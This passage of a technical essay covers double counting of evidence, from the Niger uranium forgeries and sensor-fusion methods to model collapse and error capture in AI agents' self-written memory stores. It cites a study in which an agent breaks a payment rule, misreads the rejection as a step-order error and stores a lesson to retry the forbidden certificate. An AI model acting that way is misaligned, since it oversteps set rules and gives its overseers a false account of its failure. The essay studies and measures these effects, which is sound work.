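The directive's rules on agreement between sources are weaker. The office strongly encourages, but does not require, analysts to add a statement about their sources as a whole, including which ones are "meaningfully corroborative". It also does not explicitly require them to check whether two sources share an origin. In the Niger case, the endnotes would have shown that three reports came from one foreign service, because analysts normally identify a foreign service by its country. An analyst who also cited the French would have followed the rule by listing a second country, but would still have counted the forgeries twice.

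To find the overlap, someone would have had to ask each service where its information came from. The CIA did ask once, in February 2003, when it wanted a foreign service to confirm that its information about Niger had not come from another country's service. The CIA was told that the information was of "national origin". Censors removed the country's name from the published account, so readers cannot compare this assurance with what the US learned about the French a month later.

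Agencies must remove sourcing information from any product they release to the public. This protects informants, but it means outside readers cannot tell whether two published claims came from the same source. According to Pangea Research, a companion standard from 2024 covers open sources, including how analysts should document their use of AI tools and cite data that a commercial provider has collected and repackaged.

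### Data incest

Stations in a sensor network take measurements and exchange estimates. Suppose stations A and B measure the water level in a tank. A gets 100 cm and B gets 104 cm, each with a variance (average squared error) of 4, so a typical error is 2 cm. Precision is the inverse of variance, here 1/4. When two estimates have independent errors, their precisions add, so the stations together should report 102 cm with a precision of 1/2, or a variance of 2.

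Suppose instead that each station treats every incoming estimate as new. A sends its estimate to B, which merges it with its own and sends the result back. A then merges that result with its original estimate, although half of the result is A's own measurement. The stations keep repeating this exchange.

| Message | Merged estimate | Variance the receiver reports |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 102.0 cm | 2.00 |
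| B to A | 101.3 cm | 1.33 |
| A to B | 101.6 cm | 0.80 |
| B to A | 101.5 cm | 0.50 |

After two more messages, the variance at A is down to 0.19. In units of one measurement's precision, the reported precision has followed the Fibonacci sequence through 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, though nobody has measured the tank again. The estimate is still only half a centimetre from the correct average, but A now reports a typical error of 0.44 cm when the real one is about 1.45 cm.

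Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) call this "rumor propagation" in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*. "Data incest" is another common name, used in *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017). The Niger story spread in a similar way, except that the stations began with two real measurements.

### Leaving out what the neighbor sent

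Belief propagation, a method for combining evidence across a network, prevents the echo with a rule about what each station may send:

message from B to A = B's own evidence + everything B has received from neighbors other than A

In the example, B sends A only its own measurement of 104 cm. A combines this with its own 100 cm and gets 102 cm with a variance of 2. If the stations repeat the exchange a hundred times, they send the same messages and get the same answer.

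The rule still lets information pass between stations that aren't directly connected. Suppose a third station, C, is connected only to B and has also taken a measurement with a variance of 4. B's message to A combines the measurements from B and C, with a precision of 2/4. A adds its own 1/4 for a total of 3/4. That gives a variance of 1.33, which is correct for three independent measurements. However, B can't broadcast one message to everybody, because A and C must each get a version without their own contribution.

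The guarantee holds only if there is a single route between any two stations. With a direct link between A and C, the three stations form a loop. A's measurement goes to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it back to A, which counts it as new information. This happens even though no station has returned a message to the neighbor that sent it, as the rule requires. If all three keep exchanging messages, after ten rounds each will report a variance of 0.19, although the correct figure is still 1.33. Engineers also use belief propagation on networks with loops, notably to decode error-correcting codes, and it often works well there, but the result is approximate.

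### Subtracting what both sides already know

With a channel filter, a station may send its whole estimate. The filter keeps a record of the information that has already crossed a particular link, and the receiver subtracts it:

1/P = 1/P(A) + 1/P(B) − 1/P(shared)

P is the merged variance, P(A) and P(B) are the two stations' variances, and P(shared) is the variance of the estimate they already have in common. After A's first message, B has a variance of 2, and the filter has recorded A's measurement, with a variance of 4, as shared. When B replies, A calculates 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/2, which gives the correct variance of 2. The filter makes the same subtraction for the estimates, which gives 102 cm.

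If B now takes another measurement of the same quality, its precision rises to 3/4. The filter subtracts the 1/2 that the stations already share, so A ends up with 1/2 + 3/4 − 1/2 = 3/4, and only the new measurement has changed A's estimate.

The two ends of every link must keep matching records, and a lost message can make those records differ. If the water level changes, the filter also has to update the shared estimate. Moreover, each filter tracks only its own link. Suppose A sends its measurement to both B and C, and C merges it and sends the result to B. The link between C and B has carried nothing before, so its filter subtracts nothing. B therefore counts A's measurement twice and reports a variance of 1 instead of 1.33.

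### Merging estimates of unknown origin

Covariance intersection is meant for stations that have no idea how much their information overlaps. It takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of adding them:

1/P = w × 1/P1 + (1 − w) × 1/P2

P1 and P2 are the variances of the two estimates, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses, usually to make P as small as possible. The merged estimate weights the two inputs in the same proportions. Because the weights add up to 1, information that both estimates share is never counted more than once.

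Naive fusion of two copies of one estimate with a variance of 4 adds their precisions, 1/4 + 1/4, and gives a variance of 2, as though the copy were a second measurement. Covariance intersection weights the precisions by w and 1 − w before adding them. The total is w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4, so the variance stays at 4 whatever the weight.

The method does not use the correlation between the two estimates' errors, so it must give the same answer whether or not the estimates are copies. The variance of the average of two equally good estimates depends on that correlation.

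| Correlation between the errors | True variance of the average | Naive fusion | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (copies) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Naive fusion understates the variance in every row but the top one, while covariance intersection never does, a property engineers call consistency. *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network* (2019) therefore recommends covariance intersection when the correlations are unknown. If the errors are uncorrelated, an ordinary Kalman filter, the standard method for updating an estimate with new measurements, is optimal. If the correlation is known, a version of the Kalman filter that accounts for it may do best.

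*Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) treats the absence of double counting as an algebraic property called self-distributivity. Suppose a station merges estimates a and b, then merges in c. It should get the same result if it merges c into a and b separately, then combines the two. Addition lacks this property because the totals are a + b + c and a + b + 2c. With equally weighted averages, both routes give a/4 + b/4 + c/2, so c has the same influence even though the second route uses it twice.

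Covariance intersection overestimates the uncertainty when the sources really are independent. Averaging ten independent measurements, each with a variance of 4, gives a variance of 0.4, but covariance intersection still gives 4. For a single quantity such as a water level, the best it can do is keep the more precise of two estimates and discard the other.

Covariance intersection does better when it estimates several quantities at once. Suppose two microphones locate a leak on the plant floor. One microphone's estimate has a variance of 1 m² from east to west and 9 m² from north to south, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 m² in both directions. That is twice the 0.9 m² it would be if the microphones' errors were known to be independent, but the combined estimate is still much more useful than either microphone's alone.

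Funk and colleagues aim to recover some of the lost precision. In many networks, engineers know that certain errors are independent, for instance because they come from separate instruments, even if they do not know how the rest are related. Funk and colleagues replace the single weight w with several, so that the method is cautious only where the information might overlap. They also give a general procedure for finding the tightest safe bound for any pattern of dependence.

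### From numbers to prose

Agents that exchange messages could adopt the rule from belief propagation fairly directly. If the maintenance agent tells a scheduling agent about the leak and later asks it about pump 3, the scheduling agent should leave out what it heard from the maintenance agent, so in this case it would have nothing to report. A shared store is harder to handle because any agent can read a record, rewrite it and save it for the others, so the same observation can reach a reader by many routes. These routes form loops, and belief propagation and channel filters lose their guarantees in networks with loops.

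Subtraction has no direct equivalent in prose either. Once an agent has written "pump 3 leaks, probably a failed seal, and staff have filed a ticket", no operation can remove Monday's signal and leave the rest. The agent can instead keep a list of root observations with each record and compare the lists. If two records both list Monday's signal, the agent counts it once, whatever route the records took. This is more robust than a channel filter because it works in a network with loops, but it fails if a single rewriting step drops the list.

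For records without such a list, covariance intersection suggests a sensible default, and prose does not always need a covariance matrix to use it. *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* mentions a generalization to any probability distribution. For a yes-or-no claim it amounts to a weighted geometric average of the odds:

merged odds = (odds 1)^w × (odds 2)^(1 − w)

Merging two records that each justify odds of 4 to 1 for a leak gives odds of 4 to 1, and merging four gives the same. The maintenance agent would stay at 80% confidence on Thursday, whereas multiplying the four odds would have taken it to 99.6%.

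This caution leaves the agent underconfident if the ticket turns out to be a technician's own observation. If that observation was as reliable as the sensor, the agent should be 94% confident but will still be at 80%. Being cautious about evidence also doesn't always lead to the safest decision about the pump. If a missed leak could flood the plant, the agent may do more harm by discounting a genuine second report than by counting one signal twice.

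The engineers' guarantees require each input to come with an honest measure of its own error, which written records often lack. A note that "pump 3 leaks" contains no probability, and an agent that assigns one afterwards is guessing. A station that receives a badly wrong estimate with a small variance will also pass the error on, even if it avoids double counting. Similarly, if every agency had counted the Niger documents exactly once, they would still have been relying on a forgery.

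The inputs must also concern the same quantity. Two stations that measure one tank clearly meet this condition, but the uranium claim kept changing. In the first version, Niger planned to ship several tons. Later, it had signed an agreement for 500 tons a year, and eventually the claim was that Iraq had sought uranium somewhere in Africa. Evidence of a signed agreement supports the claim that Iraq sought uranium, but evidence of a vague approach in 1999 is weak evidence that anyone signed an agreement. Before merging such records, an agent has to judge how far their claims match, which formulas for fusing variances can't determine.

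Copying can leave traces in prose that it doesn't leave in numbers. The forged documents mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, a date that fell on a Friday. One of the CIA's reports from the foreign service contained the same wrong weekday. Two independent sources would be unlikely to share such a mistake, so an analyst who compared the texts could have suspected a common origin without knowing how either had reached Washington. An agent that omitted or corrected the weekday when summarizing the report would have removed that clue.

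## Training models on their own output

Like notes, reports and messages, training can carry a claim back to its author, though more slowly. Developers train language models largely on text from the web. People publish what the models write, and the next crawl collects some of it as training data for the models' successors. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop, and they call the damage it can do "model collapse". As with an agent's notes, the problem is that a page a model generated can read just like one a person wrote from observation.

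### The simplest case

Suppose the model is only a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean and a variance. A program fits the curve to 100 real pressure readings from a pump, draws 100 artificial readings from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial ones, and carries on. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does. With n readings,

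expected variance after a refit = variance before it × (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. Each refit also moves the mean at random, and after 100 generations it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. The program ends up with a narrower curve in the wrong place. It reports more precision without having measured anything, as the two stations did when they kept exchanging estimates of one water level.

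Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100%, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. A few runs with very large variances keep the expected variance high, while the median run has only about 36% left after 100 generations, or 13% without the correction.

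How fast the variance shrinks depends on the sample size. With 10,000 readings per generation, we would expect the program to keep 99% of its original variance after 100 generations. But this example includes only sampling error, and real models make other errors too.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue every passage in the training set, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model still wrote about architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second set of runs, they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes over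 the data instead of five, so the retained data may not fully explain the difference.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of repeatedly training image generators on generated images. When each model trained only on images generated by earlier models, faint cross-hatching on generated faces became more visible with each generation, and quality and variety both fell within five generations. Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline. Adding enough new photographs in each generation stopped it, and a modest amount of generated data could then even help.

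They also found that selecting which outputs to train on kept quality up but made variety fall faster. People who publish generated images usually pick the good ones, and many generators have a setting that favours typical outputs. The church tower experiment had a similar selection effect because it generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual wording before the next model is trained.

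Both teams mostly discarded old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when it accumulates instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, began with a test loss of 1.82 (lower is better). When new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the stories accumulated, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation. More data alone doesn't explain the difference, since a purely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate still gave a loss of 2.18. Sampling more conservatively made replacement far worse, with a loss of 9.85 by the tenth generation.

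GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" data in this experiment. The loop only required the original collection to stay in the pool, but the models trained on it could learn no more about the world from it than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had put in.

The team also calculated the error exactly for linear regression. Each generation's data adds fresh noise. If the data accumulate, generation i makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first generation's did. The total from all generations therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's contribution, because that is the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. If each generation replaces the last, every generation adds as much error as the first.

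| Training data for the 100th model | Squared error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 100 |
| The same, but 100 times as much of it | 5.2 |
| The real data plus all models' output so far | 1.63 |
| 100 times as much real data | 0.01 |

### Whether that counts as collapse

The last two rows explain much of the later dispute. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the 100th model is still about 160 times worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts this as avoiding collapse because the error stops growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse relative to a model trained on the same amount of real data, and by that definition the same result is a severe collapse.

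Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two teams interpreted the same graph differently. It came from an experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues kept their real photographs and added generated ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the real data had only delayed degradation, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau to mean that collapse had been avoided.

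Schaeffer is a party to this dispute, having worked on both the accumulation study and the survey of definitions. But the survey fairly points out that the most alarming forecasts assume developers delete all earlier data, which they have little reason to do. The survey also treats the loss of rare cases as a serious problem. In an experiment with generated faces, accumulation preserved the main kinds of variation, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared, a loss that an average error can hide.

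### How much real data is enough

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) give the most optimistic answer. They return to the Gaussian, but the program keeps all its data, with no labels showing which readings are real. Even if every reading after the first 100 is artificial, the expected variance never falls below 98%, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacement. If each new batch also contains some fixed share of real readings, however small, the estimates converge on the true values. This holds even if the share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

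The error can take a long time to fall. As long as less than half of each batch is artificial, it falls as fast as it would with real data alone, up to a constant factor. Above half, it falls more slowly. If 90% of each batch is artificial, the paper's equations imply that cutting the squared error of the mean to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much if all the data is real. Labels of origin would make most of that extra data unnecessary.

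Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, are less optimistic. They model a generator that chooses among many separate outcomes, such as words, and makes small training errors as well as sampling errors. Their guarantee against collapse requires, among other things, that

human items per generated item × probability of the rarest outcome > largest training error

If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million and training can be off by one in 10,000, the proof requires more than 100 human items for each generated one. A lower ratio may be enough in practice, but the requirement shows why rare facts are the difficult case. Every reading helps estimate a Gaussian's mean and variance, while a model can learn a fact that appears on three web pages only from those pages.

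Findings differ on whether models can safely train on a mix of real and synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports experiments on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using training data that was up to half synthetic. Modest shares of synthetic data did no harm, and larger models tolerated more. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a "robust negative result" in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. This work doesn't establish a single safe percentage, because the answer depends on the task, the model's size, how it generates its output and the definition of collapse.

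### Checking the output first

Developers who deliberately train on synthetic data seldom use it unfiltered. They run generated code, grade answers or have another model discard poor samples. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a second network, the verifier, kept only the most realistic tenth of the images. The generator reached a score of 21.2 on a scale where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of one trained on all 60,000 real digits. Retraining without the verifier made the generator much worse.

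The improvement came from the 60,000 real digits that the verifier had learned from. In a second test, on news summaries, the verifier compared each generated summary with one that a person had written. In both cases, the filter brought outside evidence into the loop by accepting or rejecting each output.

The verifier's accuracy limits what checking can achieve. For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training pull the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose a tank's true level is 100 cm and the verifier's estimate is 101. A model that starts at 104 improves as it moves to 101, but one that starts at 100.5 gets worse. In the digit experiment, models trained with weaker verifiers plateaued early or declined, much as the theory predicts. Training on verified synthetic data therefore avoids collapse, but the model picks up the verifier's errors, and a verifier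 trained on the same model's output would add little.

### What is on the web, and what records of origin can do

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

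AI-generated or AI-edited text appears on 33% of English-only pages but 17% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. These figures don't measure how much of a training set is synthetic, because developers filter and weight what they crawl, and an AI-edited page may report something a person saw. They do suggest that where a page comes from is already a useful, if rough, guide to whether its text is synthetic.

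The date an archive collected a page is the most reliable record of the page's origin. Visokay and colleagues treated pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2022 as human-written, and a commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 as AI-written. The crawl date is harder to fake than a date printed on the page, because the archive recorded it when it collected the page. But an old archive contains nothing about later years, so Shumailov and colleagues expect early collectors to have a lasting advantage.

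Dataset provenance records, which list where a collection came from and how its makers produced it, can cover newer material. The same web study shows their value. The researchers knew that one of the detectors had trained on part of a benchmark, so they left that benchmark out when they measured how often the detector catches fully AI-generated English text. This lowered the figure from 90% to about 73%. If they had kept the benchmark in, they would have underestimated AI text on the web by about a fifth. But such records often describe only the last step. LAION-5B, a large image collection from the web, includes pictures from several older generators, and a record could accurately describe them all as "collected from the web" without showing that they were generated.

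Where no record exists, developers can fall back on detectors, which fail often.

| Error of the open detector in the web study | Rate |
|---|---|
| Misses fully AI-generated English text | 28% |
| Misses AI-generated text in other languages | 64% |
| Flags human text on English-only pages | 4.5% |
| Flags human text on pages that mix English with another language | 28.5% |

On English-only pages, a filter with these error rates would lower the share of pages with AI text from a third to about an eighth. On mixed-language pages, it would discard more than a quarter of the human writing. Adding a second detector can lead to double counting. Visokay and colleagues left a newer detector from the same developer out of their estimate because it missed many of the same texts.

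Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator puts into its output, should cause fewer false alarms but work only for generators that use them. If half of the AI pages on the web carried a readable watermark, removing those pages would lower the AI share from 24% to about 14%. Alemohammad and colleagues also worry that self-consuming loops could amplify watermarks, which are small artificial patterns like the cross-hatching that such loops amplified.

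### A legal duty to deal with feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't require provenance tags, but a provider could hardly show that it had addressed a feedback loop without knowing which inputs came from the system itself.

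The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and the safety of water supplies, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law (The National Law Review, July 2026).

It is unclear whether the article covers an agent that keeps notes. The maintenance agent's earlier output does influence its later input when it reads its own ticket, but its model doesn't change between Monday and Thursday, and the Act doesn't define continued learning. A provider could argue that writing to a file isn't learning, though the effect on the agent's behaviour may be the same.

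### How an agent's store differs

Results about training don't apply directly to a store that an agent reads and writes while it works. Developers can easily put the same real data into every generation, whereas an agent has to spend time or money each time it checks the pump. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that the timing of an agent's checks therefore matters, as well as the amount of checking.

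Training averages over a whole corpus, while an agent reads only a few records at a time. Suppose 30% of a large store is false. A model trained on all of it gets 30% false data every time. An agent that reads five records at random finds all five true 17% of the time, and at least three of them false 16% of the time. Two agents with identical stores can therefore reach opposite conclusions on the same question, and each will then add its conclusion to its store.

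## How an error spreads through a store the agent writes and reads

Chen and colleagues tested this loop by having language models answer one question 150 times from a store and adding each answer to the store. The store began with ten records about an invented company, nine of them false in the main experiment. In one example, the true third-quarter revenue of "Palgrove Dynamics" was 28.35 million, and the false records listed it as 28.36 million.

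At each step, a program drew eight records at random, a model read them and answered the question, and the program added the answer as a new record. Nothing in the prompt revealed the right figure or warned of errors, and the program never removed a record. The team invented the companies so that no model could know the answer from its training and the team could trace every false record.

### The copy function

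The false share, f, is the fraction of the store's records that give a wrong figure. The copy function, γ, gives the chance that the model answers wrongly as a function of the fraction of retrieved records that are false. Chen and colleagues measured γ by counting answers during the runs, with five models and 44 invented topics. They call a run captured if more than half of the store's records are false at the end.

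| Model | Wrong answers with 4 of 8 records false | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Capture rate simulated from these rates | Actual capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 61% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

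To get the simulated rates, the team replaced each model with a program that answered wrongly as often as the copy function specified. The simulated rates match the real ones fairly well. The match held up when the team measured the function on half of the topics and used it to predict the other half, with an average error of 7 to 8 percentage points. But the function has to be measured on many topics. One measured on only three had predicted a capture rate of 9% for Gemma.

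In a store of n records, a wrong answer raises the false share by (1 − f)/(n + 1), and a right answer lowers it by f/(n + 1). Averaging over the two gives the drift equation:

change in f per step ≈ (γ(f) − f) / n

Here γ(f) is the model's average chance of answering wrongly over all possible random draws from a store with false share f. If γ(f) is less than f, the false share tends to fall. Each answer also changes that share less as the store grows.

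Nothing can delete the one true record in the starting store, so at most 159 of the 160 records (99.4%) can be false after 150 answers.

### Two outcomes and little in between

Of the 220 runs, 173 ended captured, with an average false share of about 95%. In another 39, the false share fell to 31% or less. Only eight runs finished in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been spread evenly. The false share averaged 79% over all runs, but only 18 runs came within ten percentage points of that. A developer who averaged contamination across many such stores would get a figure that describes very few of them.

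Chen and colleagues compare the two most extreme runs of Gemma. Both runs began with nine false records out of ten, and in each, the model read seven false records and one true one at the first step.

| Answer number | Run that recovered: false records read, answer, false share afterwards | Captured run: false records read, answer, false share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, true, 82% | 7, false, 91% |
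| 2 | 6, true, 75% | 7, false, 92% |
| 3 | 7, false, 77% | 8, false, 92% |
| 4 | 6, true, 71% | 7, false, 93% |
| 21 | 4, true, 32% | 8, false, 97% |
| 150 | 2, true, 7% | 8, false, 99.4% |

The recovering run gave the true figure 148 times out of 150, and the captured run never gave it. The two runs had the same settings but concerned different invented companies, which may explain the difference. In a related experiment with nine topics, all five models ended with mostly clean stores on five topics and mostly false ones on the other four. The models had no information showing which figure was right, so a recovery doesn't show that a model identified the true one. The figures themselves or the order of the records may have favoured the true answer on some topics and the false one on others.

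This is also a reason for caution about the middle of the copy function. Captured runs seldom pass through it, so the rates for four or six false records come largely from runs that were recovering. The same model may copy more readily on other topics. Gemma ended captured in 10 of 20 runs that started with one false record in ten, which no one would expect from its average rates.

The drift equation doesn't predict the outcome of a single run either. For four of the five models, the average drift was towards the truth over most of the range, but their capture rates were still 68% to 82%. The two outcomes depend on the copy function rising with the number of false records. When the team simulated a reader that answered wrongly 30% of the time regardless of what it read, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false.

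A run's direction becomes clear early. In the first 15 runs, the change in the false share by step 2 predicted the outcome 12 times, and the change by step 30 was no better a predictor. Chen and colleagues first attributed this to the growth of the store, which makes each new record a smaller fraction of the total. They then showed that at any point in the first 49 steps, a run could in principle still reach either extreme, so they withdrew the explanation and have no other.

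A store filled mostly with false records still contains some true ones. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly from a single random draw only 13% to 23% of the time. But when each model answered from eight separate draws, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. The agent could recover the right answer if it had a way to tell which record held it.

### When a single falsehood spreads

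Suppose false records are rare and the agent retrieves k records at a time. The chance that a draw includes a false one is then about k × f. If the model copies it with probability γ(1/k), the chance of a wrong answer is about k × f × γ(1/k). The false share grows if this is larger than f, which means

γ(1/k) > 1/k

The share of false records cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how rare the falsehood is. With eight records per draw, an error spreads if the model repeats a lone false record more than one time in eight.

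Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on real facts, using the capitals of 36 places from the database Wikidata and planting another real capital as the falsehood. In 360 runs that started with 10% false records, the rule was right 353 times (98%) about whether the false share would end higher or lower. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 19 runs ended captured, so always predicting a fall might have been right up to 95% of the time. The team also measured the copying rate in the same runs, so the rule described their direction rather than forecasting it.

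Models repeated false capitals less often than false revenues. When all eight retrieved records were false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time in the least familiar third of cases and 41% in the most familiar third. In runs that started 90% false, Granite and Ministral had a combined capture rate of about 17% with capitals, compared with 70% and 82% with invented companies. The models copied invented facts more readily than falsehoods about the least familiar capitals, though Chen and colleagues had expected the two to be similar. The main experiment therefore probably overstates the danger for facts that a model has partly learned. However, an agent's notes are often about things its training never covered, such as pump 3.

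Larger models did no better on the invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, although the team had predicted a combined rate below half. Neither is among the strongest models today, but a stronger one might not do better. If nine out of ten records give the same false figure and nothing shows where they came from, even a perfectly rational reader who took them for independent reports would repeat it. To avoid the error, the reader would need to know how many of the records were its own earlier answers.

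Contradictions between false records did not seem to expose them. In a further 300 runs, the team planted three different falsehoods at once. The number of false records read predicted the models' answers much better than the size of the largest group of records that agreed.

### How search changes the outcome

Agents often use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and retrieve the records whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. When Chen and colleagues switched from random retrieval to this method, the outcomes became more extreme.

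| Retrieval method | Capture rate, starting 10% false | Capture rate, starting 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 53% | 93% |
| Embedding search | 3% | 100% |

Embedding search made capture less likely when most of the starting records were true, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The search could not favour the true records, because the question contained no figure to match and the true and false records differed by one digit. It kept returning nearly the same records. In one trial, it retrieved an identical set of eight on all 59 consecutive steps, while random draws never repeated a set. The model therefore seldom read its own new answers, and the starting records decided the result. A common keyword search, which the team tested only on fixed stores, returned the eight oldest records on the topic.

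Random retrieval thus understates how much an agent's first notes may matter. The agent will rarely see later notes that contradict them, whether those are mistakes or corrections. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only ten topics per model. The team's explanation, that search removes the variation in what the model reads, also did not pass a test they had set in advance. The capture rate fell from 45% to zero as they held more of the eight records fixed and drew the rest at random, but it did not fall steadily.

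### Checking the world early

A grounded write is a record that someone or something checked against the world when the agent wrote it. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records during the 150 steps and varied only the timing. Each arm had 15 runs, which started with 90% of the records in the store false.

| When the true records arrived | Capture rate |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.33 |
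| At the end | 0.40 |
| Never | 0.47 |

Part of the reason is dilution. Adding 15 true records to the starting store, where nine of 10 records are false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them to the finished store, where 159 of 160 records are false, lowers the false share only from 99% to 91%. Early records also change what the model reads next, and so what it writes.

The order is more reliable than the rates. The figure of 0.47 without grounding came from three topics, and the same setup gave 0.79 on 44 new topics. Early grounding also produced a drop of only 0.27, short of the 0.33 the team had required. But the order held in a much larger experiment with 1,980 runs and between 45 and 120 true records. With 45 true records, the final false share averaged 59% of its maximum when they came early, 67% when they were evenly spaced and 77% when they came late.

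This is a reason for the maintenance agent to have somebody look at pump 3 on Monday, before it writes the note, the summary and the ticket. But the agent may not know on Monday which of its many notes will matter by Thursday. An early check of a pump can also go out of date, which couldn't happen in the experiment because the true revenue never changed.

Late checks are weak in this experiment partly because each true record counts as only one more record. If an agent could tell grounded records from its own answers, it could let a single late check outweigh 150 copies.

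### Checking records before they enter the store

An admission check tests a record before it enters the store. Chen and colleagues tried a simple check that appended the model's answer only if the answer agreed with the majority of the eight records the model had just read. They also tried source labels, which helped some models and hurt others.

The check helped or made no difference for all five models when one record in ten was false, but made all five worse when nine in ten were. In a repeat with three models and seven new topics, the average final share of false records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the check, and 99.4% for each model with it. Any eight records from the starting store include at least seven false ones, so a correct answer could never match the majority, and the check blocked every correction while admitting every repetition of the planted error.

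A check can work much better if it uses evidence from outside the store. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store lessons from past tasks. Such an agent can fall into what the paper calls the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which it makes a mistake, defends the mistake when it reflects on the task, and stores it as advice. An accurate record of the failure would not count as a trap. In the paper's example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and it stores a lesson to reorder them and try the certificate again.

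Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, has three stages. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts, along with the task's rules and the feedback from its tools, and proposes lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately against the same evidence, and the lesson enters the store only if both approve.

Three human annotators checked lessons from retail customer service tasks for endorsed errors, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found such errors in 22% of lessons when an agent reflected on its own attempt, 11% when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

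Requiring both reviewers to agree seems to have helped. One reviewer missed 40% of the bad lessons and the other missed 32%. Both missed the same 12%, close to the figure of about 13% expected if their errors were independent. Their errors were much less correlated than those Kohli found among AI judges, though Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons, so the 12% is uncertain. But under the stricter rule, the pair also rejected 18% of the good lessons.

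Bad lessons affected what agents did later. Zhu and colleagues took cases in which an agent had retrieved a confirmed bad lesson, and reran the tasks with the lesson left in place, removed or corrected, 60 times each. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the error in 30% and succeeded in 55%, and with the corrected version, 20% and 65%. The errors that remained after the lesson was removed suggest that the model was already prone to some of them.

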